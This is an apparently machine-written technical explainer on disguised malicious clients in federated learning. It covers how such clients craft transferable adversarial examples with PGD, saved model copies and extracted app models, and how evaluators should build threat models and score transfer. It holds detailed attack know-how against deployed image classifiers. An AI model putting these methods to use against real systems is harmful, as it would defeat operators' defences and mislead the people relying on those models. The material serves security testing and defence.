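# Adversarial Examples from Disguised Malicious Clients in Federated Learning

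## Federated learning, adversarial examples and clients that hide their purpose

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They developed it with phones in mind, because typed text and photographs are useful for training keyboards and image classifiers, but much of this data is too private or too large to upload.

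The server never sees the clients' data, so its operator knows little about who controls each client. A malicious client can exploit this by contributing honest updates during training, then using its data or its copy of the model to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify them. A client that takes part honestly in training and attacks only afterward is called a disguised client. Li, Gao and Wang (2023) studied such clients in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*.

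### One round of federated averaging

A neural network makes predictions using a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, does this in rounds.

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into batches of size $B$, moves the weights a little way down the slope of the loss after each batch, and goes through its whole dataset $E$ times. A client with 600 images, batches of 50 and five passes makes 60 of these small moves. It then returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages what it receives, giving more say to clients with more data:

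$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients picked for the round and $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them. (The original pseudocode prints the sum over all clients, but when only some take part the fractions add up to one only if $n$ counts those clients alone.)

Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 images, and they return values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one of the network's weights. The server averages these values in proportion to the image counts, so the new global value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.44, where a plain mean would give 0.37. It does the same for every other weight. The smallest client has a tenth of the influence on this round, and it has no influence on the next round unless the server picks it again.

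McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two networks produces a useful model by training pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network when both started from the same weights, but it was bad when they started from different random weights. FedAvg depends on shared starting weights, so every selected client must receive the current global model before it trains.

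*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduces FedProx, a common variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$ to each client's loss to keep local weights close to the global ones. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg typically drops.

### Clients with different data

Straying is a problem mainly because clients' data differ. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and neither collection resembles the photos taken by the whole population. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

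To study the effect in controlled experiments, researchers usually divide a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave 500 training images to each of 100 clients. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that sum to one. A single concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how similar the clients' mixes are. With a very large $\alpha$, every client has the same mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client has images from only one class.

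At the low end, with five clients per round and one local pass each, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35%, compared with 86.0% for a model trained centrally. Adding momentum at the server (a running average of past updates) kept accuracy above 75% in the same setting, so some of the loss came from the optimiser rather than the data.

Papers define $\alpha$ differently, which matters when comparing their experiments. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, so with ten equal classes each class gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full $\alpha$ and treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten classes, 0.5 under the second convention equals 5 under the first. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the share of a class that makes up 10% of the data on average varies between clients with a standard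 deviation of about 24 percentage points under the first convention and about 12 under the second.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who wants an adversarial example does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. For a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

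$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The constraint, called the perturbation budget, limits $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the input, to $\varepsilon$. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 of the range is eight levels up or down. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values.

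That last point explains much of the damage. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, many tiny changes add up if each has the right sign. If the average size of a weight is $m$, changing each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in this way shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$, the same as moving 96 inputs with average-sized weights across their full range.

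They turned the observation into an attack with one step, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells, for each number in the image, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves each number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered using a budget of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget allows large changes, up to a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

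Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Each repetition recomputes the gradient at the current image, takes a smaller step of size $a$, and projects the result back inside the budget:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(s)} + a \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(s)};\theta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ is clipping when the budget limits each number separately. With a budget of eight levels and steps of two, a value that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches 128 after four steps, and clipping then holds it there. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step because a neural network is only roughly linear, so the best direction changes as the input moves. PGD may not find the worst input within the budget, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a better search. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a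 defence that trains a network on the inputs PGD finds.

Perturbation budgets are directly comparable only when they use the same measure of size. Li, Gao and Wang run ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, also take ten steps but limit the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 4.5. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the longest perturbation that 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.74. If Kim and colleagues used the same scale, their limit allows a considerably longer perturbation.

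### Why an example made on one model fools another

PGD needs the model's gradients, which an attacker often can't get. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model, craft adversarial examples on it, and count on some of them fooling the target model too. This is called transfer. It has puzzled people since the first papers on the subject, because separately trained networks have quite different weights.

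Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out a condition for it. For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by roughly the inner product of $\delta$ with the target's own input gradient. The attacker, however, has pointed $\delta$ along the surrogate's gradient. When the budget limits overall length, putting the two together gives

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert \cdot R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\lVert \nabla_x \hat\ell\rVert\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell\rVert},$$

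where $\hat\ell$ is the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ the target's. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and goes by the name of gradient alignment. At $R = 1$ the surrogate is as good as the target itself, at 0.3 the attack achieves about 30% of the loss increase that full knowledge of the target would give, and at 0 it achieves nothing. The formula also shows that a target with small gradients is harder to fool whatever the surrogate. A further influence, which lies outside the formula, is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of data: if it changes a lot, the attack has probably fitted an accident of one training run. Experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, among other data, bore this out, though the derivation treats the loss as linear near the input and will be less exact for large perturbations.

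Similar gradients usually go with similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's predicted class changes. Kim and colleagues measured both between clients' models on CIFAR-10. Clients that shared one global model had a boundary distance of zero, while clients that trained alone were 24.2 apart on ordinary inputs. Their gradient alignment scores were 0.00 and 1.31 respectively, where a lower score means better alignment. These scores appear to be angles, since a cosine can't exceed 1, so they need converting before they can be compared with $R$.

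In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the similar gradients of separately trained models to the data. Images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, so two classifiers trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features.

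In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network misclassified it, relabelled it with the mistaken class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person. In one version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would consistently give wrong answers. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations. They then trained five different architectures on data made this way from one network. The architectures that learned most from the data were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This is good evidence that shared non-robust features cause adversarial examples to transfer between networks, but it doesn't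 show that they are the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues note that others have built adversarial examples that don't use such features.

A more recent account links the transfer of attacks between networks to how correlations in the data shape each network's internal geometry. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one concept then disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data and controlled how strongly the inputs were correlated. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network arranged its concepts differently. The figure was 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations ran through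 the whole dataset, which forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

Those transfer rates come from a toy task. Stevinson and colleagues found that real image classifiers trained from different random starts develop similar overlaps, and that attacks follow these overlaps. They present superposition as sufficient for vulnerability, not as necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports compatible results in toy models and in ResNet18, a standard image network, but could test the link in only one direction in ResNet18.

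Whether an attack transfers to another model also depends on whether the attacker alters the input or the model's internal activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their random initialization. Perturbations of the input image transferred between copies. Perturbations of the internal activations were just as effective on the network they were made for, but mostly did not transfer, because two networks can compute nearly the same function with different internal activations. A disguised client submits altered inputs, so its attack is the kind that transfers.

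These accounts give conflicting predictions about how well a disguised client's attack will transfer in a federation. The client's data helped train the target, so its surrogate should have many of the same fragile features. But if the data are heterogeneous and the client holds only two classes out of ten, its surrogate will have learned from correlations that the rest of the federation doesn't share. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked images, found that transfer depends on the pairing of surrogate and target, so a low transfer rate may only mean that the tester chose a poor surrogate.

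### Poisoning, evasion and where the disguised client stands

Attacks on a learning system happen either before or after training ends. Poisoning happens before, when the attacker corrupts training data or updates to damage the finished model. After training, the attacker can use evasion, which means feeding the model adversarial examples without changing the model itself.

| Stage | Poisoning client | Disguised client |
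|---|---|---|
| Joining | Prepares corrupted data or updates | Brings ordinary data |
| Training rounds | Sends updates meant to damage the global model | Sends honest updates |
| After training | Often has nothing left to do | Crafts adversarial examples and submits them |

Backdoor attacks are a form of poisoning in which the attacker acts both during training, by planting a hidden response, and afterwards, by triggering it with a chosen input. The disguised client plants no such response and influences the global model only as an honest client with the same data would.

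Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion. Demontis and colleagues explain that a poisoner has to predict how the model will train on the corrupted data, which puts one optimisation problem inside another, whereas evasion needs only the gradients of an existing model. Poisoning is also more exposed to defences, because corrupted updates pass through the server, where robust aggregation rules can limit the influence of outliers. A disguised client sends no corrupted updates for these rules to limit. Kim and colleagues, who call the attack "internal evasion", observe that the client can compute it entirely on its own machine after training, so neither the server nor the other clients could detect it during training.

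## Deciding what a malicious client can know

How dangerous a disguised client is depends on what it holds on its own machine. A federation may look fairly safe against a client that has only its own photographs, but be defenceless once that client has copied the model out of the app. Assessing a federation therefore has to begin with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

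Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge with three labels. A white-box attacker knows the target's weights fully, a grey-box attacker partly, and a black-box attacker not at all. Papers apply the labels inconsistently. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study a client that uses its own local model to attack others. They call this setting black-box when they define the threat and grey-box when they describe the experiments. Listing what the attacker has is safer: whose data, which weights, from which round, and how many queries to the target.

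### From a client's own data to an exact copy

Li and colleagues assume that a malicious client has only its own training data. Their attacker pools the data of the clients it controls, trains a surrogate model from scratch, and relies on adversarial examples transferring from the surrogate to the federated model. This is the least access an assessor can assume, because engineering can't take away a user's own data. The attack can already work well when the attacker controls a few percent of the clients.

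In personalised federated learning, clients train together but each ends up with its own variant of the model. A malicious client can use its variant as a surrogate for the others. Kim and colleagues class this as grey-box knowledge, and in their tests adversarial examples made on one variant fooled other variants less often than they did when all clients had copies of a single shared model.

Under plain federated averaging, the client receives the global weights. If the operator deploys those weights, the client doesn't need a surrogate model, because any adversarial example that fools its own copy will also fool the deployed model.

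Kim and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker by comparing insiders with outsiders. They used three datasets, CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity photographs, which they sorted into 16 classes by attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat) and Fake News (news articles labelled genuine or fake), and spread each unevenly over 40 clients. They trained a shared model with FedAvg and, for comparison, had each client train alone. Every client then attacked every other client with ten-step PGD. To represent an outsider, they trained a second FedAvg model from a different random seed and crafted adversarial examples on it. The table gives clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy, which is the share of adversarial examples a model still classifies correctly.

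| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, insider | Adversarial accuracy, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Each client alone | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Each client alone | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fake News | Each client alone | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

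The zeros for FedAvg are unsurprising, given identical weights and a generous perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the outsider did almost as well as the insider, so hiding the weights would have helped the defender very little. It would have helped more on the other two datasets.

However, this outsider is unusually well equipped. Training a second FedAvg model takes a whole federation's worth of data, and Kim and colleagues appear to have reused the same clients' data. The comparison therefore shows how much the weights help an attacker who already has everything else. A real outsider would probably do worse, so the advantage of taking part would be larger than the table suggests.

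Training alone looks much safer, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers clean accuracy by 55 points. The apparent safety is also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's data and adversarial accuracy on the attacker's data. A model trained on one client's few classes may misclassify another client's images even when they are unperturbed. In a test with 50 clients on CIFAR-100, models trained alone had an accuracy of 0.29 on clean data and 0.04 against insiders. Either the attack or the unfamiliar images could explain that drop.

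### Saved copies from earlier rounds

The protocol doesn't stop a client from keeping every model it receives. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, define such an attacker for hospital networks. It sees only its own data, but it knows the model's architecture and the global weights from each round, and it can query the model and compute gradients. It doesn't tamper with training. They assume the motive is fraud, such as altering a scan so that an insurer's model approves a claim.

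The same group worked out a use for the saved models in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023). The client keeps a stored perturbation, which they call cross-round noise, and improves it as training goes on:

1. When a new global model arrives, the client compares the model's output on a perturbed image with its output on the clean image.
2. It computes which change to the perturbation would widen the difference, and subtracts the average change in each colour channel to keep the adjustment moderate.
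3. It brings the result back inside the perturbation budget and carries it into the next round.

After training, the attack starts from this perturbation instead of the random one PGD normally uses. The experiments used three clients, 50 rounds, and images of brain tumours (meningioma and glioma) and lymph-node tissue. The clients and the server added noise to the weights for privacy, so the attacker's model wasn't identical to its victims'.

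A single attack step using noise gathered over the last ten rounds changed 63.9% of predictions on the meningioma scans, compared with 33.0% for 40 steps of ordinary PGD. It changed 70.6% compared with 63.8% for glioma, and 90.9% compared with 82.3% for tissue. The single step was also about 30 times faster, taking 0.2 seconds per batch of scans compared with 6.8 seconds.

Part of this advantage comes from the settings. The perturbation budget was 0.05 and each step was 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its random starting point. Ordinary PGD often ran out of steps before it could use the full budget. The timings also seem to leave out the work the attacker did earlier, during training.

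Darzi and colleagues also tested an attacker who submits only the examples that already fooled its own model. Ten rounds of noise raised PGD's success against the other clients from 74.9% to 82.3% on glioma and from 79.9% to 86.9% on tissue, but barely changed it on meningioma. With the one-step fast gradient sign method, success on tissue fell from 90.7% to 86.0%. Saved copies reduce the computation an attack needs and sometimes make it more successful.

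Copies of the model saved during training matter more to an attacker who lacks the final model. In an appendix, Li and colleagues used such copies as surrogates to attack a model that had reached 90% accuracy after about 75 epochs. They report the transfer rate, which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target, counting only examples whose clean versions both models classify correctly.

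| What the attacker used | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Copy from epoch 20 | 89.98% |
| Copy from epoch 40 | 91.45% |
| Copy from epoch 60 | 94.66% |
| Data from 1% of clients | 2.49% |
| Data from 10% of clients | 57.69% |
| Data from 30% of clients | 83.91% |
| Data from all clients | 68.94% |

An early copy did better than the best data-only surrogate. The exact figures need some care, though. Li and colleagues list a "white-box" attack at 91.48%, which is below the copy from epoch 60, yet an exact copy of the target must score 100% by the definition of the transfer rate. Their paper gives the same 91.48% elsewhere as the rate between two centrally trained models, so the "white-box" entry may describe a different pair of models. It is also unclear which target the saved copies were tested against. The large gap between old copies and surrogates trained on one client's data is still credible,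 because a copy from the target's own training run already has much of what the target learned.

The number of model copies a client collects depends on how often the server picks it. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a client's latest copy will be about ten rounds old, on average, when training ends. The chance that a given client receives all of the last ten models is one in ten billion. In Darzi and colleagues' three-client federation, the attacker could collect a copy every round. They did not test an attacker with copies from scattered rounds, which is what a phone picked only occasionally would have.

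### Clients that have left

A former client keeps its data and its last copy of the model. Xiong and colleagues allow the attacker to be a "previous client", although they don't test departed clients separately. They find that attacks succeed less often as the weights of the attacker's and victim's models move apart. Further training moves the global model away from the old copy, so a former client's attacks should succeed less often over time.

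A client's advantage may shrink slowly after it is removed. If Li and colleagues' saved copies came from the target's own training run, a client that left about a quarter of the way through could still fool the finished model with nine out of ten of its examples. An operator could retrain from new random weights, but the departed client would then be in roughly the position of Kim and colleagues' outsider, whose examples came from a model with a different seed and still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.02. Removing a client stops it from receiving new weights, but the operator shouldn't count on this to make the old ones useless.

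### Adding queries

An attacker who can query the target can label images with the target's answers and train a surrogate on them, which pulls the surrogate's decision boundary toward the target's. Li and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than the basic version of their data-only attack. But the data-only attack did better at every size they tried when the attacker split its data among simulated clients and used federated training for the surrogate.

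When CIFAR-10 is split among 100 clients, each client holds 500 images, so an attacker needs 500 queries to obtain as many labels as one client has, and 5,000 to match ten clients. Li and colleagues point out that many services charge for queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. That argument holds when the model runs on the operator's server, but when it runs on the attacker's own phone, queries are free and the operator may never see them. An attacker can also combine queries with its training data. Li and colleagues expect the combination to be stronger but do not test it.

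### Whether users can get at the model

Kim and colleagues treat clients having the model as a normal part of federated learning, since the server has to send them the weights for training. Li and colleagues object that real products hide the weights. Their example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word. A user takes part by installing an app, and the provider can encrypt or seal off both the training and the communication with the server. To get the model, an attacker would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic. Li and colleagues consider this much harder than behaving honestly and keeping one's own data.

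Some of the disagreement depends on the type of federation. A hospital's administrators usually control the machines that run the training software and can read the weights from disk or memory, so Li and colleagues' objection is weak there. It is stronger for phones, where the user controls the device but did not write the software.

Studies of ordinary phone apps suggest that they often protect their models poorly. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from three stores for machine-learning models, counting a model as protected only if its file was encrypted. According to the summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all, and 66% of the protected ones were still open to extraction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps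 that extracted 16,500 models, and a tool called DeMistify that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 top apps (83%).

Even large vendors don't always encrypt their models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files that Apple ships with its operating systems on six platforms, and found the weights stored in plaintext.

Some evidence also supports Li and colleagues. *THEMIS* (2025), a project on watermarking models inside apps, tried a published extraction method on several real apps with encrypted models, and some attempts failed. In some cases the extracted model lacked the description of its inputs and outputs needed to run it. In others the app decrypted the model with unfamiliar code, so the tool searched the wrong place and recovered an invalid file. *THEMIS* partly fixed the first problem by tracing the app as it ran and filling in missing descriptions. The second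 is harder to fix because developers can write their own decryption code, and nobody has a complete list of it.

None of these studies looked at federated learning, and a company able to run a large federation may protect its models better than the average developer. But an attacker needs to extract the model from only one phone, because every client in a plain FedAvg system receives the same weights, and whoever extracts them can pass them on. Li and colleagues' assumption describes an ordinary user well but is too weak for a determined attacker, unless the operator has tested the app against extraction.

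### What trusted hardware changes

An operator can go further by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. One on the server can keep the operator from reading clients' updates, but clients still receive the model. Only trusted hardware on the client's device can keep the weights from the client.

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, designed a defence of this second kind, called Pelta. The protected area on phone processors may have only 30 MB of memory, while large image models can exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the layers nearest the input. PGD works backward through the network, from the loss to the pixels, and can't finish the calculation without the hidden layers. For one large image model, hiding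 1.34% of the network took about 15 MB.

The experiments simulated the hardware by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, and attacked 1,000 images that each model had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the large model's adversarial accuracy against PGD rose from 1.2% to 99.2%. Its accuracy was still 90.6% against a stronger automatic version of PGD, but the smaller ResNet-56's accuracy fell to 57.1% under the same attack.

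These results are for a prototype against a fairly limited attacker. The attacker replaced the missing calculation with a randomly initialised operation that stretches the last visible gradient back to the size of an image. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that a better-prepared attacker could train a substitute for the hidden layers, but argue that doing so before a new model replaced the old one would take too much time and computing power. They also assume that the hardware has no leaks, and state that Pelta gives no protection against black-box attacks.

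That last limit matters most for disguised clients, which have real training data and can query the shielded model as often as they like. This is enough to train a surrogate outside the protected area, even though trusted hardware on the device denies them an exact copy of the model.

### Why honest updates reveal nothing

An operator might hope to catch the attacker during training, but a disguised client sends the same updates as an honest client with the same data. Suppose a detector looks at an update $u$ computed from data $D$ and decides whether to raise a flag. Both kinds of client draw $u$ from the same distribution, so

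$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{disguised}, D) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}, D).$$

A detector that caught 90% of disguised clients would also reject 90% of the honest clients with similar data. Collecting updates over more rounds doesn't help, because the equality holds for the whole sequence of updates. The detector may well flag a disguised client whose data are unusual, but it would flag an honest client with those data just as often.

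The same holds for Darzi and colleagues' attack, even though the client starts preparing it during training. The client computes the cross-round noise separately and never puts it into an update. An operator has to look beyond the updates for signs of trouble, by checking who is registering, whether apps have been modified, and what inputs reach the finished model.

### One attacker with several clients

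One attacker may control many clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An attacker can compromise real devices, for example with malware, or create fake clients by registering accounts and running them in phone emulators. Studies of compromised clients usually assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of the clients, while studies of fake clients usually assume more than 10%. Mozaffari and colleagues consider large numbers of fake clients unrealistic in well-protected systems such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, but plausible in federations that run on less secure third-party software.

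They illustrate the costs with internet-connected cameras. Suppose criminals sell control of hacked devices for $1 each and one device in a hundred runs the right application. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must buy control of 10,000 devices for $10,000. A hundred fake clients cost $100, because they can run on any device.

Mozaffari and colleagues were studying poisoning, where the number of clients determines how far the attacker can push the global model. For an attack by disguised clients, the two kinds differ in what they give the attacker. Fake clients have no real data, so they add little to a data-only attack. They do receive the global model whenever the server picks them, and one fake client is enough to obtain a copy if the software doesn't protect the model. More accounts let the attacker receive the model in more rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the clients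 each round, an attacker with 20 accounts has about an 88% chance of receiving any given round's model.

Compromised clients have real data, but a few of them may have very little. When Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 1,000 clients, the one client they compromised had one aeroplane image and no images from three of the ten classes. Three compromised clients together still had no images from one class.

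The cost of a data-only attack therefore grows with the size of the federation. At the prices above, the data of 3% of clients would cost $3,000 in a federation of 1,000 clients and $3 million in a federation of a million. An attacker who can extract the model needs only one client in either case.

### From the deployment to a threat model

More than one row of the table below may apply to the same system, in which case the attacker has everything listed in those rows. It makes sense to test the best-informed attacker first. A test with surrogate models is still worth running afterward, because a model can hinder PGD by hiding its gradients, as Pelta does, and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples made on another model.

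| Fact about the deployment | Assume the attacker has | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations run the training software on their own machines | The final model and every earlier copy they received | PGD on the deployed model itself |
| A phone app stores the model without hardware protection | The final model, after one successful extraction | PGD on the deployed model itself |
| Trusted hardware on the device hides the first layers | Its own data, the visible layers and free local queries | Surrogates trained on client data and the model's answers; substitutes for the hidden layers |
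| The weights stay hidden during training, and the finished model runs only on the operator's server | Its own data and as many queries as the service allows | Surrogates trained on client data, with and without queries |
| Each client ends with its own variant | Its own variant | Attacks from each client's variant on the others |
| Clients can leave while training continues | Their own data and the last copy they received | Attacks from saved copies of different ages |
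| Anyone can register an account | Copies from most rounds, unless the software hides them, but little real data | Attacks from the newest copy that any account received |
| Only verified devices can join | Real data from a small share of clients, often below 1% | Surrogates trained on the data of randomly chosen clients |

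## Testing and scoring transfer to the global model

When a federation hides its weights, an evaluator has to attack the global model through surrogates, as a disguised client would. This test is easy to run, but the choice of score can change which of two systems looks safer.

### The procedure

Li and colleagues worked in roughly this order, with CIFAR-10 as their main dataset:

1. Divide the training data among the clients and save the division. They gave 500 random images to each of 100 clients.
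2. Train the global model on all the clients, including those that will later turn malicious. They used a tenth of the clients per round and, for the image network ResNet50, five local passes and up to 400 rounds.
3. Pick some clients at random and mark them as malicious.
4. Pool the marked clients' data and train a surrogate on it from new random weights.
5. Perturb test images that neither model has trained on, using the surrogate's gradients. Their default was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.
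6. Give the perturbed images to the global model and count its errors.

The evaluator can choose which clients are malicious before or after training the global model, because disguised clients train honestly and the choice doesn't affect the result. One global model can therefore be reused for dozens of random selections of malicious clients, and only the surrogates need new training. Saving the division of data among clients matters most when their data is heterogeneous. A random sample of the training images has a more even mix of classes than a real client's data, so a surrogate trained on it would probably be better than the attacker's.

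### Transfer rate and transfer accuracy

Let $f'$ be the surrogate, $f$ the global model, $y_i$ the correct label of test image $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ the version of that image perturbed on the surrogate. Li and colleagues define four overlapping sets of images.

| Set | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $f'(x_i) = y_i$ | The surrogate is right on the clean image |
| $s_2$ | $f'(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i$ | The surrogate is wrong on the perturbed image |
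| $s_3$ | $f(x_i) = y_i$ | The global model is right on the clean image |
| $s_4$ | $f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i$ | The global model is wrong on the perturbed image |

With $N$ test images, the two scores are

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \cap s_4|}{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3|}, \qquad \text{transfer accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|s_4|}{N}.$$

Transfer accuracy is simply adversarial accuracy on examples made with another model. A successful attack raises the transfer rate and lowers the transfer accuracy.

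As an illustration, take 1,000 test images, of which the global model misclassifies 80 before any attack.

| Images | Number | Global model wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right on the clean image, surrogate wrong on the perturbed one | 650 | 455 |
| Global model already wrong on the clean image | 80 | 80 |
| All others | 270 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 535 |

The transfer rate is 455/650, or 70%. The transfer accuracy is 1 − 535/1,000, or 46.5%. The 535 errors include 80 images that the model already misclassified before the attack. Clean accuracy was 92%, so the attack lowered accuracy by 45.5 percentage points.

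This effect is large in Li and colleagues' own results. They attacked federated ResNet50 models with examples from a surrogate trained centrally on all the data. Transfer accuracy was 24.28% on CIFAR-10 and 22.72% on ImageNet200, a larger collection of photographs, so the ImageNet200 model looks slightly worse off. But the transfer rates were 71.94% and 54.00%, which points the other way. Most of the discrepancy comes from clean accuracy, which was about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on ImageNet200. The attack took away about 66 points in one case and 32 in the other. (The ImageNet200 attack also had a smaller budget, 2/255, so the lower transfer rate doesn't show that the model itself is harder to fool.)

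A weak surrogate distorts the transfer rate because fewer images count toward it. Suppose an attacker with one client's 500 images trains a surrogate that classifies far fewer clean images correctly, so only 300 of the 1,000 test images qualify. If 210 of them fool the global model, the transfer rate is again 70%. But the global model might now misclassify only 350 perturbed images in total, for a transfer accuracy of 65% instead of 46.5%.

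The remaining images are also unusual. A model trained on little data mostly gets the easy images right, and the global model probably classifies those correctly by a wide margin, which would lower the transfer rate. If the malicious clients hold only two of the ten classes, the transfer rate will cover only those two. An evaluator should always report how many images qualified. Among the images the global model got right when clean, it also helps to report the share it got wrong after the attack, $|s_3 \cap s_4|/|s_3|$, because this measure tests every surrogate on the same images. In the example, this share is 49% for the stronger surrogate and 29% for the weaker one.

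Which score is more useful depends on whether the attacker can choose the image. An attacker who can submit any image can easily test examples on the surrogate and submit only those that fool it, so the transfer rate roughly predicts how often they will work. If the attacker needs a particular image misclassified, such as a scan attached to an insurance claim, the success rate over all the images the model originally classified correctly is a better guide.

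### Attacks between clients and gaps in loss

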